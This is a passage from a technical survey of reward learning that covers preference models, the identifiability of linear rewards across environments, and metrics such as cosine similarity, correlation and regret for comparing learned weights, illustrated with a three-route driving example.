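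In one study, fifty people learned the rewards of a delivery game and then gave 1,812 preferences between segments. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the summed-reward model and led to better policies. Other researchers have since looked for a compromise. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a model in which people add the rewards within a segment to the value they anticipate at its end, and *SP3O* (2026) places its preference model between summed reward and regret. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids the choice by comparing whole trajectories. The summed-reward and regret models agree when these trajectories share a start, run to the end and involve no chance.

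A learner that uses the wrong model can still produce a good policy. According to *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), a learner that fits summed rewards to regret-based preferences approximately recovers each action's advantage under the optimal policy, and maximising this advantage gives an equivalent policy. This works if the learned reward can take any form. A learner restricted to weights on the two road features can't fit people's preference for the first 3 km of B over the first 3 km of A. Even a flexible learner's reward includes the layout of one city, which makes it little use for interpreting the weights or applying them elsewhere.

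The distinction hardly matters for most current language-model training, where people compare complete answers and each answer counts as one step. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that it matters for step-by-step reasoning, because people judge an unfinished argument by where it is likely to lead.

### Training people to follow a model

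Researchers can try to influence people to follow the preference model, rather than changing the model to fit people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of doing this in the delivery game: displaying each segment's summed reward or regret, teaching people to calculate one of the two, and changing only the wording of the question.

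Displaying the numbers moved people's answers significantly towards either model, but this method requires already knowing the true reward. Teaching also worked for both models, with ten people in each group. Rewording the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards summed reward, but "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect in the original game.

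Following a preference model more closely did not always lead to better learned rewards. People trained to judge by summed reward did so, but the rewards learned from their answers performed relatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the summed-reward model's identifiability problems, which remain no matter how closely people follow the model.

Training in one game also transferred unevenly to another with different rewards. People trained on summed reward still followed that model in the new game, but training on regret did not significantly change how well answers fitted the regret model. The researchers suspect fatigue, since calculating regret is hard work and these participants reported more difficulty concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's answers in the new game already fitted the regret model better than the answers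 of people trained on summed reward fitted theirs.

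## Learning from several environments

When route B is closed, the weight vectors (1,1) and (−1,−1) explain a driver's choices between A and C equally well. Once B reopens, a car with the first vector takes it and a car with the second avoids it. People usually want to use a learned reward outside the environment where the data was collected, so a combination of weights that the observed choices did not constrain can start to matter. One remedy is to observe the same person in another environment, where the options differ in other directions.

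### Choosing environments for the demonstrator

Amin and Singh let the learner choose the environments. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square x. The agent could behave this way if only x were rewarding, or if another square, y, also carried a reward too small to be worth a detour. Moving the walls distinguishes the two explanations. In one new maze, the agent's path shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, which limits how much more x can be worth.

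If the learner can set any transition probabilities, a small number of environments is enough to recover a reward that depends only on the state. The learner first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay or move to the other state in the pair. The agent's choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state, and a similar tournament finds the worst. In every other state, the learner then gives the agent a choice between staying for good and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent is indifferent, the state's reward is 1 − α on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The learner can search for every state's α at the same time by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, the procedure takes about 21 environments.

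The only remaining ambiguities are the reward's scale, an added constant and the possibility that the agent is indifferent to everything. No experiment can remove them.

Amin and Singh call this much control over the environment unrealistic. If only some environments are available, their algorithm repeatedly picks the one that guarantees the largest reduction in the volume of reward functions consistent with the agent's behavior, whatever the agent does. They tested it on 10×10 mazes in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had a reward of 0. With a single maze, even their best estimate was off by more than 5 for at least one square.

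### Two environments and a noisy demonstrator

When the demonstrator is noisy, a second environment can be enough to remove the ambiguity of potential shaping. Cao and colleagues consider two agents who have the same reward but face different transition probabilities or discount factors. Each agent's policy gives an expression for the reward, and the two expressions must agree:

λ log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)]

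This gives one linear equation in the unknown soft values V₁ and V₂ for each state and action. In a city with a million junctions and four exits from each, there are four million equations and two million unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that the equations determine the reward up to a constant if the two environments differ enough. This means that, when the log terms are removed from the equations, every solution has at least one of V₁ and V₂ constant across states.

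For example, suppose that wherever a driver wakes up, one road leads to the coast and another to the city. The driver may value the coast road itself, with weight w_road, and also value each morning on the coast, with weight w_coast. Both places offer the same choices the next day, so the log-odds of taking the coast road are

(w_road + γw_coast)/λ

With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, log-odds of 1.9 could mean that both weights are 1, or that the driver cares only about the road and gives it a weight of 1.9. Data from a second driver with the same weights and γ = 0.5 distinguishes the two cases, because that driver's log-odds are 1.5 in the first and 1.9 in the second. A change in dynamics can also distinguish them. If floods send half of the cars on the coast road back to the city, the first driver's log-odds fall to 1.45 in the first case and stay at 1.9 in the second.

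### The rank test for linear rewards

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turned this condition into a test that a computer can run, and extended it to linear rewards. The unknowns are V₁, V₂ and w. Each action contributes two groups of equations, and the table shows what multiplies each unknown.

| Equations | V₁ | V₂ | w |
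|---|---|---|---|
| Both policies imply the same reward | I − γ₁P₁ | −(I − γ₂P₂) | 0 |
| That reward is linear in the features | I − γ₁P₁ | 0 | −Φ |

P₁ and P₂ hold the transition probabilities for the action in the two environments, and Φ holds the features of taking it in each state. Multiplying V₁ by the block I − γ₁P₁ gives V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] for each state s. The log-probabilities are known, so they go on the other side of the equations and don't affect the test.

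Stacking the rows for all actions gives a matrix with 2|S| + k columns, where |S| is the number of states and k the number of features. When no feature is redundant, the observer can recover w exactly if the matrix has full column rank, meaning that only the zero vector satisfies the equations without the log terms. If some combination of the features has the same non-zero value everywhere, the rank is at most 2|S| + k − 1, and the reward is identifiable only up to a constant.

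The two-road example has two states and two features, so its matrix has six columns. If both drivers have a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and face the same dynamics, the rank is 5, because raising w_coast by 1 and lowering w_road by 0.9 changes neither policy. If their discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, the rank is 6 and both weights are identifiable.

For unrestricted rewards, the matrix has only the columns for V₁ and V₂, and the required rank is 2|S| − 1. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and all passed the rank test. But the test always fails, for any number of experts, if the state includes a variable that changes on its own whatever the agent does. For example, a firm that dislikes recessions but can't influence them makes the same decisions as one that doesn't mind them.

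The paper's investment model has such a variable, a firm's productivity. With 400 states, the rank for an unrestricted reward is 552 instead of the required 799. The true reward is a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and new investment. When the reward is restricted to these three features, the matrix reaches its full rank of 803, and the observer recovers the weights (1, 1, −1) exactly. The restriction removes the ambiguity because no combination of the features depends only on productivity.

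### What a single environment leaves open

Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave a linear reward ambiguous. Let D₁ and D₂ be the spans of the feature differences in two environments. If D₂ contains a direction outside D₁, some weight vector other than w* fits all possible feedback from the first environment but contradicts some from the second. Let u be the part of that direction perpendicular to D₁. Adding a multiple of u to w* changes no comparison in the first environment, but a large enough multiple with the right sign reverses one in the second. For example, if B is closed in the first environment and open in the second, u points along (1,1). Subtracting (2,2) from w* = (1,1) gives (−1,−1), the vector that avoids B.

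Ambiguity can also remain when D₁ is the whole weight space. With B open, for example, the choices of a driver who never errs still fit a wedge of possible weights, and observing the driver in a city with other routes could narrow it. Larian and colleagues sampled 200 layouts of a small grid with two features and found that the region of possible weights ranged from a thin wedge to a much larger area.

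Their teaching method applies Brown and Niekum's greedy covering twice, first to pick environments that together can reveal every available half-space, then to pick items of feedback within those environments. The experiments used 50 grid worlds and 50 worlds with lava to avoid. The researchers held out ten of each for testing and repeated the whole procedure with ten random seeds. For demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops, rewards learned from the selected feedback had zero regret in the held-out grid worlds and near-zero regret in the held-out lava worlds. Uniform teaching, which spread the same number of queries at random across the environments, left some regret in every case.

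The method's advantage did not come from using more environments, since for demonstrations in the grid worlds it used 4.3 on average, compared with 5.2 for uniform teaching. The method did worst with emergency stops, which required 12 environments in the lava worlds. In the paper's maps of 50 such worlds, emergency stops left a mean regret of 0.188, while the other kinds of feedback left none.

The teacher in these experiments knows the true weights, but a learner does not. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how a learner can choose environments for a soft-optimal expert with a known temperature. They measure the information from an environment by the Hessian of the min-max loss. For the driver with weights (1,1) and λ = 1, a trip with B closed gives more than twice as much information about the trade-off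 between the two kinds of road as a trip with B open (8 against about 3.5). However, the trip with B closed gives no information about the overall scale of the weights.

The learner first cycles through all the available environments until its estimate is reliable. It then repeatedly picks the environment that offers the most information in directions where it has gathered little. A learner with many trips from the closed city and few from the open one would ask for a trip with B open. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret in the worst of the available environments shrinks like 1/n after n rounds, and this rate doesn't depend on how many environments there are. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the other methods tested to learn an equally transferable reward. One of those methods, from *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*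 (2022), has no such guarantee on regret. In that paper's own tests, it designed mazes one after another and located all the goal squares and most of the lava.

### Transfer without full recovery

Many uses of a reward don't require recovering it exactly. An observer who has seen only choices between A and C knows w₁ − w₂, which is enough to predict any choice between routes of equal length, in any city. Rolland and colleagues give a general condition for transfer from two environments to a third. Every reward that fits the first two experts leads to an optimal policy in the third environment exactly when observing another expert there would not narrow down the reward further.

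One experiment used a grid where wind pushes the agent around. The reward can't be identified from any number of experts, because the agent can't influence the wind. However, after four experts with different wind patterns, observing more added nothing, and the learned reward produced the optimal policy under a new pattern.

These conditions assume that the observer knows each expert's policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that a rank test can mislead an observer who knows the policies only approximately. Its example has two states, one of which earns a reward of 1 per step. Actions have no effect on the next state in the first environment and almost none in the second. The pair of environments passes the rank test however small the effect is, yet a learner who gets the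 sign of the reward wrong can still explain both experts almost perfectly. In a third environment, the agent can choose whether to stay in the better state. At λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent with the true reward leaves that state 34% of the time, and an agent with the reversed reward leaves it 64% of the time.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. In each environment, the shaping terms form a subspace. All of these subspaces contain the constant rewards, so the first principal angle between any two is zero, and the second, θ, measures how far they differ. If both experts are within ε of optimal under the learned reward, a policy optimized for that reward in any other environment has regret of at most a constant times ε/sin²(θ/2). Halving a small angle makes this bound about four times as large.

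For transfer to environments similar to the expert's own, a single expert is enough. The closer the transition probabilities, the smaller the possible regret.

The constants make these guarantees weak in practice. With exponential noise, four actions and γ = 0.9, the bound for two experts includes a factor of 4¹², or about 17 million. The angle was still a useful guide in simulations where one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds widened the angle, and the learned reward then transferred better to a south wind.

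### Rewards in games

In a game, the other players are part of the environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower with a linear reward who responds soft-optimally. In the main example, rangers decide how often to patrol each part of a reserve and poachers decide where to go. If poachers choose among four sites, their behaviour under one patrol schedule gives three log-ratios, each a linear equation in the weights. If the reward has five features, at least two dimensions of weight space remain undetermined, however long the rangers watch.

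Bergerault and colleagues therefore aim for less than exact recovery. The learned reward only has to predict the poachers' responses well enough for the rangers to choose a good schedule. The paper proves that in some games, no single fixed strategy for the leader (here, the rangers' schedule) reveals enough to do this, even with unlimited observations.

Rangers can get around this by varying their own schedule, which changes the average features of each site and supplies new equations. The proposed algorithm chooses the schedules that are most informative given its current estimate. After K observations, the rangers' loss is of order 1/√K, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. This is slower than the 1/n rate for a single agent. A small error in an agent's own reward causes a loss proportional only to the square of the error, whereas the rangers' loss can be proportional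 to the error in the responses they predict. In an anti-poaching simulation, the algorithm roughly matched or outperformed all the other methods tested, including some that learned from samples of equilibrium play.

### When nobody can choose the environment

Researchers often can't place a demonstrator in the environments they would like. They can't rebuild a city, for example, to learn one driver's preferences. Villin and colleagues argue that in some settings researchers do have this control. A robotics laboratory can easily change the mass or friction of an object, and a driving simulator can change road conditions, whereas each demonstration takes a skilled person's time.

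Rolland and colleagues answer that environments also change on their own, particularly in finance. A single person who adapts to the changes supplies the same equations as several experts in different places. This works only if the person notices each change, adapts fully to it, and keeps the same reward throughout.

Natural changes may also be of the wrong kind to identify the rewards. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, study firms whose profits depend on what their rivals do. If the payoffs are unrestricted, an observer needs to see rivals behave in enough different ways and also see changes in how today's actions affect future states. Without the latter, changes in the rivals' behaviour can't remove the ambiguity from potential shaping.

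Changes of the right kind may still be too small. If a rival enters a market with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in three environments, the resulting equations can pass a rank test and still be almost useless. In the simplest case, the observer needs about 100 times as much data when the variation is ten times smaller.

Liu and Lin examined entry by American and Southwest on US airline routes, where Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 route-quarter combinations. The rank was 42 out of 48, so the data identified some of the ways payoffs depend on the rival. Even for the best measured of these, the interval of plausible values was 52.7 log-odds units wide, while observed behaviour spanned only 8.9. Narrowing the interval to that range would take about 35 times as much information.

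## Comparing weight vectors with norms and cosines

Researchers usually test reward learning methods in simulation. They choose a true weight vector w*, simulate a person who gives demonstrations or answers questions according to it, and then check how close the learned vector ŵ is to w*. The simplest measures of closeness compare only the entries of the two vectors and ignore how a car would drive using them.

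### Distances and angles

The L1 distance adds up the absolute errors in the weights. The L2 (Euclidean) distance is the square root of the sum of squared errors, and the mean squared error is the sum of squared errors divided by the number of features, k. For w* = (1,1) and ŵ = (2,1.1), the three measures are 1.1, 1.005 and 0.505.

All of these measures are affected by every ambiguity that behaviour leaves open, including scale. For example, the vector (10,10) ranks all policies exactly as (1,1) does, but its L2 distance from (1,1) is 12.7. The vector (−1,−1) reverses every preference, yet it is only 2.8 away from (1,1).

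Cosine similarity removes the problem of scale by comparing directions:

cosine = ŵ·w* / (‖ŵ‖ ‖w*‖)

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Dividing each vector by its length before measuring the distance has the same effect. If û and u* are the resulting unit vectors, then

‖û − u*‖² = ‖û‖² + ‖u*‖² − 2û·u* = 2(1 − cosine)

For unit vectors, the cosine, the L2 distance and the mean squared error always rank estimates in the same order, so a paper that reports all three gives no more information than a paper that reports one. At a given cosine, the mean squared error shrinks as features are added. A cosine of 0.97 corresponds to an error of 0.03 with two features and 0.003 with twenty. Cosines near 1 can make estimates look more accurate than they are, because 0.97 still means an angle of 14° and 0.99 an angle of 8°.

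The cosine ignores positive scaling of the weights, but no other ambiguity. For example, if the third feature is total length, the sum of the first two, then the weight vectors (1,1,0) and (0,0,1) are equivalent but have a cosine of 0. A feature with the same value in every state causes a similar problem, because its weight affects the cosine but not the choices. One remedy is to project both vectors onto the span of feature differences before comparing them, which makes (1,1,0) and (0,0,1) identical and raises their cosine to 1.

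### Two measures called alignment

Robotics papers often call the cosine "alignment". The usual reference is *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017). Its method generates pairs of driving trajectories, has a person choose the better one in each pair, and uses each choice to update a probability distribution over weight vectors. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), the thesis that includes this work, measures convergence by the average cosine between w* and the vectors in the distribution. The distribution is initially uniform over a ball around zero, so the average cosine starts at 0. It approaches 1 as the distribution concentrates around the direction of w*.

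A year later, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, credited their alignment measure to earlier work but took the cosine of the average weight vector instead of averaging the cosines. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) and *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) also use the cosine of the average. Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences*, kept the average cosine when they learned from an expert how air taxis should land.

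The two numbers can differ a lot. If every vector x in the distribution has length 1 and their average is x̄, then

average cosine = E[x·u*] = x̄·u* = ‖x̄‖ × (cosine of x̄)

The more the vectors differ in direction, the shorter their average is, so the average cosine falls as uncertainty grows. The cosine of the average does not reflect this uncertainty.

Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, chose the average cosine over the cosine of the average because a single answer can leave a half-space of weights centred on w*. The cosine of the average is then 1, although the learner has ruled out only half of the possible directions. If the remaining directions are equally likely, the average cosine is 0.64 with two features and 0.26 with ten.

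For example, in the city with three routes, suppose a driver with weights (1,1) says only that they would prefer a route with one more kilometre of each kind of road. This leaves weight vectors with directions from −45° to 135°, centred on 45°. A car that acts on the average vector takes route B and loses nothing. A car that picks one of the remaining vectors at random takes A or C 83% of the time and loses one unit whenever it does. The cosine of the average is therefore suitable for judging a robot that acts on its average estimate, while the average cosine is suitable for judging how far the learner has narrowed down the weights.

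Mirenzi and Admoni also report regret, and their results differ between the two measures. In their study, 101 people taught a simulated robot to lay a table, taking turns with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. In one condition, the robot told them whatever would best correct its model of what they believed about its progress. The final average cosine was higher in this condition than when the robot summarised its average belief, but the participants' own teaching did not remove significantly more regret. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the final cosine also reflects the co-teacher's rounds.

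### A higher cosine and a worse route

Suppose two learners try to recover w* = (1,1) and return different estimates.

| Measure | ŵ = (0.6,1) | ŵ = (2,1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 distance | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| L2 distance | 0.4 | 1.005 |
| Mean squared error | 0.08 | 0.505 |
| Cosine | 0.970 | 0.960 |
| Returns of A, B, C under ŵ | 2.4, 3.8, 4 | 8, 8.2, 4.4 |
| Route chosen | C | B |
| Regret | 1 | 0 |

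The first estimate is better on all four measures of closeness, but a car that uses it takes the wrong route. The wedge of directions that favour B extends 11.3° above w* and 18.4° below it, so the first estimate, at 14° above, is outside the wedge, while the second, at 16° below, is inside. The cosine depends only on the size of the angle, but in this city it takes a smaller error towards scenery than towards speed to change the route.

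The cosine also depends on the units of the features. Suppose the researcher measures fast road in hundreds of metres. Every route's first feature is then ten times as large, so its weight must be ten times smaller to describe the same preferences. The true weights become (0.1,1) and the estimates become (0.06,1) and (0.2,1.1). The returns and choices don't change, but the cosines rise to 0.999 and 0.997. If the researcher uses hundreds of metres for scenic road instead, the cosines are 0.998 and 0.999, and the second estimate now looks better.

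The choice of units can make a much worse mistake look small. The vector (1,−1) describes a driver who dislikes scenery, and its cosine with (1,1) is 0. With scenic road in hundreds of metres, the cosine becomes 0.98, and with fast road in hundreds of metres, it becomes −0.98. A cosine therefore means little unless researchers report how they scaled the features. Katz and colleagues recommend scaling features to similar magnitudes, mainly because it makes sampling the weights more efficient. This also makes the cosine less arbitrary, though the recommendation does not specify what counts as similar.

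### Weighting by the variation between routes

A better-founded choice is to let the routes determine how much each error counts. Let Σ now be the covariance matrix of the route features under some distribution of routes. The weighted cosine is

ŵ·Σw* / √((ŵ·Σŵ)(w*·Σw*))

The weighted cosine is the correlation between learned and true returns, because its numerator is the covariance between the returns under ŵ and w* and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. It is unaffected by positive scaling, any constant that all routes share, and redundant features. It also stays the same when a unit changes, because the change in Σ cancels the change in the weights. The Hessian norm for noisy demonstrations and the norm for comparison data also weight each error by its effect on a set of trips.

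If the three routes are equally likely, the covariance matrix is

| | Fast road | Scenic road |
|---|---|---|
| Fast road | 2.89 | −2.67 |
| Scenic road | −2.67 | 2.67 |

The correlations are 0.40 for (0.6,1) and 0.54 for (2,1.1), which ranks the two vectors in the right order. Both are far below the plain cosines. The routes differ mainly in the trade-off between the two kinds of road, so mistakes about that trade-off greatly affect the correlation.

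The ranking of the two estimates depends on the chosen distribution. If 45% of trips use A, 45% use B and 10% use C, the estimate that chooses the wrong route has a correlation of 0.77, against 0.38 for the other. It scores higher because its worst mistake is to overrate C, which is now rare. The correlation also depends on every route, whereas regret depends only on which route comes first.

In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use a correlation of this kind to evaluate a method that designs environments for preference questions. They compute the true and learned rewards over a grid of feature vectors, taking each feature's range from sampled trajectories. In simulation, the final correlations were 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying coffee across a table and 0.906 for delivering food through a street network.

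If such a grid combines every value of one feature with every value of the others, the features are uncorrelated across it. The measure is then an ordinary cosine, with each weight multiplied by the spread of its feature. This solves the problem of units but ignores which combinations real routes offer. In the three-route city, both features range from 0 to 4 km, so the grid gives the plain cosines, 0.970 and 0.960, and again puts the estimates in the wrong order. The grid includes imaginary routes, such as one with 4 km of each kind of road, and nearly every estimate with positive weights gets those right.

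### Can a high cosine guarantee low regret?

*Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) examines whether the cosine indicates how well a robot will behave. In the main example, a robot moves at constant speed along Dubins paths, which consist of straight lines and circular arcs. It can choose its turning radius within limits. The features are the path's length and its jerk, a measure of how abruptly the motion changes, both negated so that higher is better. The true weights are (0.5, 0.5).

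| Weights | Cosine | Reward, first goal | Reward, second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, (0.5,0.5) | 1 | −5.84 | −3.39 |
| First estimate, (0.4,0.6) | 0.98 | −5.92 | −3.56 |
| Second estimate, (0.6,0.4) | 0.98 | −6.36 | −3.39 |

The two estimates have the same cosine and the same mean squared error, 0.01. For the first goal, the first estimate loses 0.08 and the second loses 0.52. For the second goal, the first estimate loses 0.17 and the second loses nothing. Wilde and Alonso-Mora also give relative reward, which is the true reward of the learned path divided by the best possible reward, with the ratio inverted when rewards are negative. Their table contains two misprints. It gives the second estimate a relative reward of 0.1 for the second goal, which should be 1 because the path is optimal, and it gives the true weights a squared error of 0.01, which should be 0.

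Their first theorem states that regret is unbounded at any cosine below 1. When ŵ and w* point in even slightly different directions, some difference in features raises the reward under one and lowers it under the other. Suppose w* = (1,1) and ŵ = (0.99,1), so their cosine is 0.99999, and a driver must choose between 1,000 km of fast road and 995 km of scenic road. The fast road is better by 5 units under w*, but the scenic road is better by 5 under ŵ, so choosing by ŵ gives a regret of 5. Making both roads a thousand times longer raises the regret to 5,000 without changing the cosine.

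The example requires ever longer roads. If the features are fixed and bounded, a high cosine does limit regret. Let μ* be the feature expectation of the best policy under w*, and μ̂ that of the best policy under ŵ. Then

regret = w*·(μ* − μ̂) = ‖w*‖ u*·(μ* − μ̂)

≤ ‖w*‖ (u* − û)·(μ* − μ̂)

≤ ‖w*‖ ‖μ* − μ̂‖ √(2(1 − cosine))

The first inequality holds because μ̂ is optimal under ŵ, so û·(μ* − μ̂) is at most zero and subtracting it cannot make the expression smaller. The second follows from Cauchy-Schwarz and the formula for the distance between unit vectors.

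The theorem and the bound are compatible because the theorem fixes the cosine and lets the feature totals grow without limit, whereas the bound fixes how far apart the totals can be. Wilde and Alonso-Mora acknowledge that they did not work out which kinds of features would allow a tighter worst-case bound.

Raising the cosine only by changing units barely tightens the regret bound. For the estimate (0.6,1), which led to choosing C instead of B, the bound is 1.41 × 3.61 × 0.244 ≈ 1.25, and the actual regret is 1. Measuring fast road in hundreds of metres raises the cosine to 0.999 but also increases the distance between the routes' features, so the bound only falls to 1.20.

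A researcher who doesn't know which policy will be optimal under ŵ has to use the largest distance between any two feature expectations. In the city this is 5.66, between A and C, so the bound guarantees a regret of at most 0.1 only if the cosine is at least 0.99992. But any cosine above 0.981 gives zero regret, because the nearer edge of the wedge for B is 11.3° from w*. The bound is also weak for long tasks. If the features at each step form a vector of length at most 1 and γ = 0.99, two feature expectations can be 200 apart. For a w* of length 1, the bound at a cosine of 0.99 is then a regret of 28, on a scale where returns run from −100 to 100.

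The advantage of the bound is that it applies to every environment whose feature expectations are no further apart.

### How closely cosine tracks reward in practice

Worst cases may be rare, so Wilde and Alonso-Mora also measured the relationship in three planning problems: a Dubins car with three features, which now included closeness to people; a driving simulator with four features; and a robot arm that serves drinks, with eight features. For each problem, they drew 100 random weight vectors with entries between 0 and 1, picked some as true weights, and treated all 100 as possible estimates instead of learning estimates. Repeating this with 40 random seeds gave 1,000 combinations of a simulated user and a planning task. The table shows the correlations between cosine and relative reward.

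| Problem | Mean Pearson correlation | Standard deviation | Range | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car | 0.41 | 0.28 | −0.30 to 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Driving | 0.45 | 0.32 | −0.39 to 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Serving drinks | 0.45 | 0.18 | −0.06 to 0.87 | 0.42 |

On average the cosine gives some indication of the reward, but for some users and tasks a higher cosine went with a lower reward. In some tasks nearly every estimate with a cosine above 0.5 was close to optimal. In others, estimates with a cosine of about 0.95 yielded less than a quarter of the rescaled reward. With a finite set of paths, a small change in the weights usually leaves the chosen path unchanged but occasionally switches it to a very different one. In the three-route city, regret jumps from 0 to 1 as the estimate crosses the upper edge of the wedge for B, so a straight line could not fit the regret well.

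These results apply more to poor estimates than to good ones. With eight features, two random vectors with positive entries have a cosine of about 0.75 on average, so few of the estimates resemble the output of a learner that has nearly converged. The regret bound also gives reason to expect a weak correlation, because a cosine close enough to 1 prevents large regret, but a low cosine can occur with any regret, including zero.

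An alternative is to measure the reward directly, but a good result in one environment may not carry over to another. According to the paper's second theorem, an estimate with a high relative reward in training can have a relative reward arbitrarily close to zero in a test environment. In the experiments, the mean Pearson correlation between relative reward in training and in testing was 0.44 for the Dubins car, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks, though the lowest correlation for serving drinks was −0.21. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest using several test environments, and possibly searching for the ones where the learned reward does worst.

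Another weakness of relative reward is that it depends on where zero lies. Route C earns 4 and the best route earns 5, so Route C's relative reward is 0.8. If every trip also earned a fixed bonus of 100 for arriving, Route C's relative reward would be 0.99, although the driver would still lose one unit by taking it.

### What papers report beside the cosine

*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* added a form of regret in 2020, because an estimate with a low cosine can still produce behaviour close to the demonstrations. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* mentions published criticism of the alignment measure but rejects regret because it studies how to learn a reward, not how to optimise one. It instead reports the log-likelihood of held-out preferences, which is the log of the probability that the learned model gives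 to answers it was not trained on.

Held-out likelihood does not require knowing the true weights, so researchers can use it with real people. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares methods this way, including on preferences from crowdworkers. It also uses recordings of real robots, where the preferred trajectory in each pair is the one that succeeded at the task.

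Likelihood depends on which questions the researchers hold out and on the scale of the weights. Suppose the driver with weights (1,1) and λ = 1 answers many questions, split equally among the three pairs of routes. The average log-likelihood per answer is −0.78 for the estimate (0.6,1) and −1.17 for (2,1.1). Likelihood therefore also favours the estimate that picks the wrong route, and both estimates do worse than tossing a coin, which scores −0.69. The second estimate scores so badly because its weights are too large. It predicts that the driver will prefer A to C 97% of the time, when the driver is indifferent. If each estimate is first multiplied by the positive number that best fits the answers, the scores become −0.682 and −0.672. Both are then better than the coin's score, and (2,1.1), the estimate that picks B, scores slightly higher.

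Other papers evaluate the trajectories that the learned reward selects. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) score 10,000 test trajectories of a robot arm with the average learned weights, pick the 20 that score highest, and report their average true reward relative to the range of true rewards in the test set. If the worst route counts as 0 and the best as 1, route C gets 0 instead of the misleadingly high 0.8, and a fixed bonus for arriving does not change the score. The score still depends on the test set, because almost any estimate will do well if most of the trajectories are nearly as good as the best.

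*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), an earlier version of the work by Tung and colleagues, shows that a much more accurate reward estimate can barely improve decisions. On a street network, its method reduced the difference between learned and true rewards by 97% compared with the best alternative. But policy accuracy rose by only one percentage point, because it was already around 90% before any questions. The reward strongly favoured reaching the goal, so even a poor estimate led to mostly correct decisions.

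The choice of measure can also affect which questions a learner asks. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) lets the user choose a measure of similarity between rewards and selects questions that should increase similarity by that measure, instead of trying to determine the weights. With three such measures, this approach had advantages over a standard method for both linear and nonlinear rewards. In the three-route city, a learner aiming for low regret could stop once every remaining direction lay inside the wedge for B, whereas one aiming for a high cosine would keep asking questions.

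## Comparing rewards by the behaviour they favour

Weighting the cosine by the variation between routes put the two estimates (0.6,1) and (2,1.1) in the right order, but a different mix of routes reversed the order. A better-founded distance would be based on how much return a policy gains or loses. It should be zero when two rewards rank all policies alike. When it is small, optimising one reward instead of the other should lose little return. It also shouldn't be large when that loss is small, or researchers would reject rewards that work well.

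### Regret and its worst case

The most direct measure is regret. A researcher trains a policy on the learned reward and measures how much true return the policy loses. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and note that its result depends on both the optimiser and the environment.

One of their tests shows how much the result can depend on the optimiser. A simulated point had to move around a wall to reach a goal, and they learned rewards for this task with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a policy and a reward together. The policy trained alongside one of these rewards earned −5.43, close to the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward. A new policy trained from scratch on the finished reward earned −27.3. The reward was apparently reasonable for the moves the first policy made, but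 not for those the new policy tried while learning.

Regret depends on the environment and can be zero by luck. For example, the weights (3,4) and (3,2) both favour route B, so mistaking one for the other causes no regret until B is closed.

A stricter measure covers all policies instead of only the best one. Let J be the return under the true reward and Ĵ the return under the learned one. An optimiser working on the learned reward may replace a policy π₁ with any π₂ for which Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁). The worst-case regret is the most that such a replacement can cost, as a share of the range of true returns:

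max [J(π₁) − J(π₂)] / (max J − min J), over all pairs with Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁)

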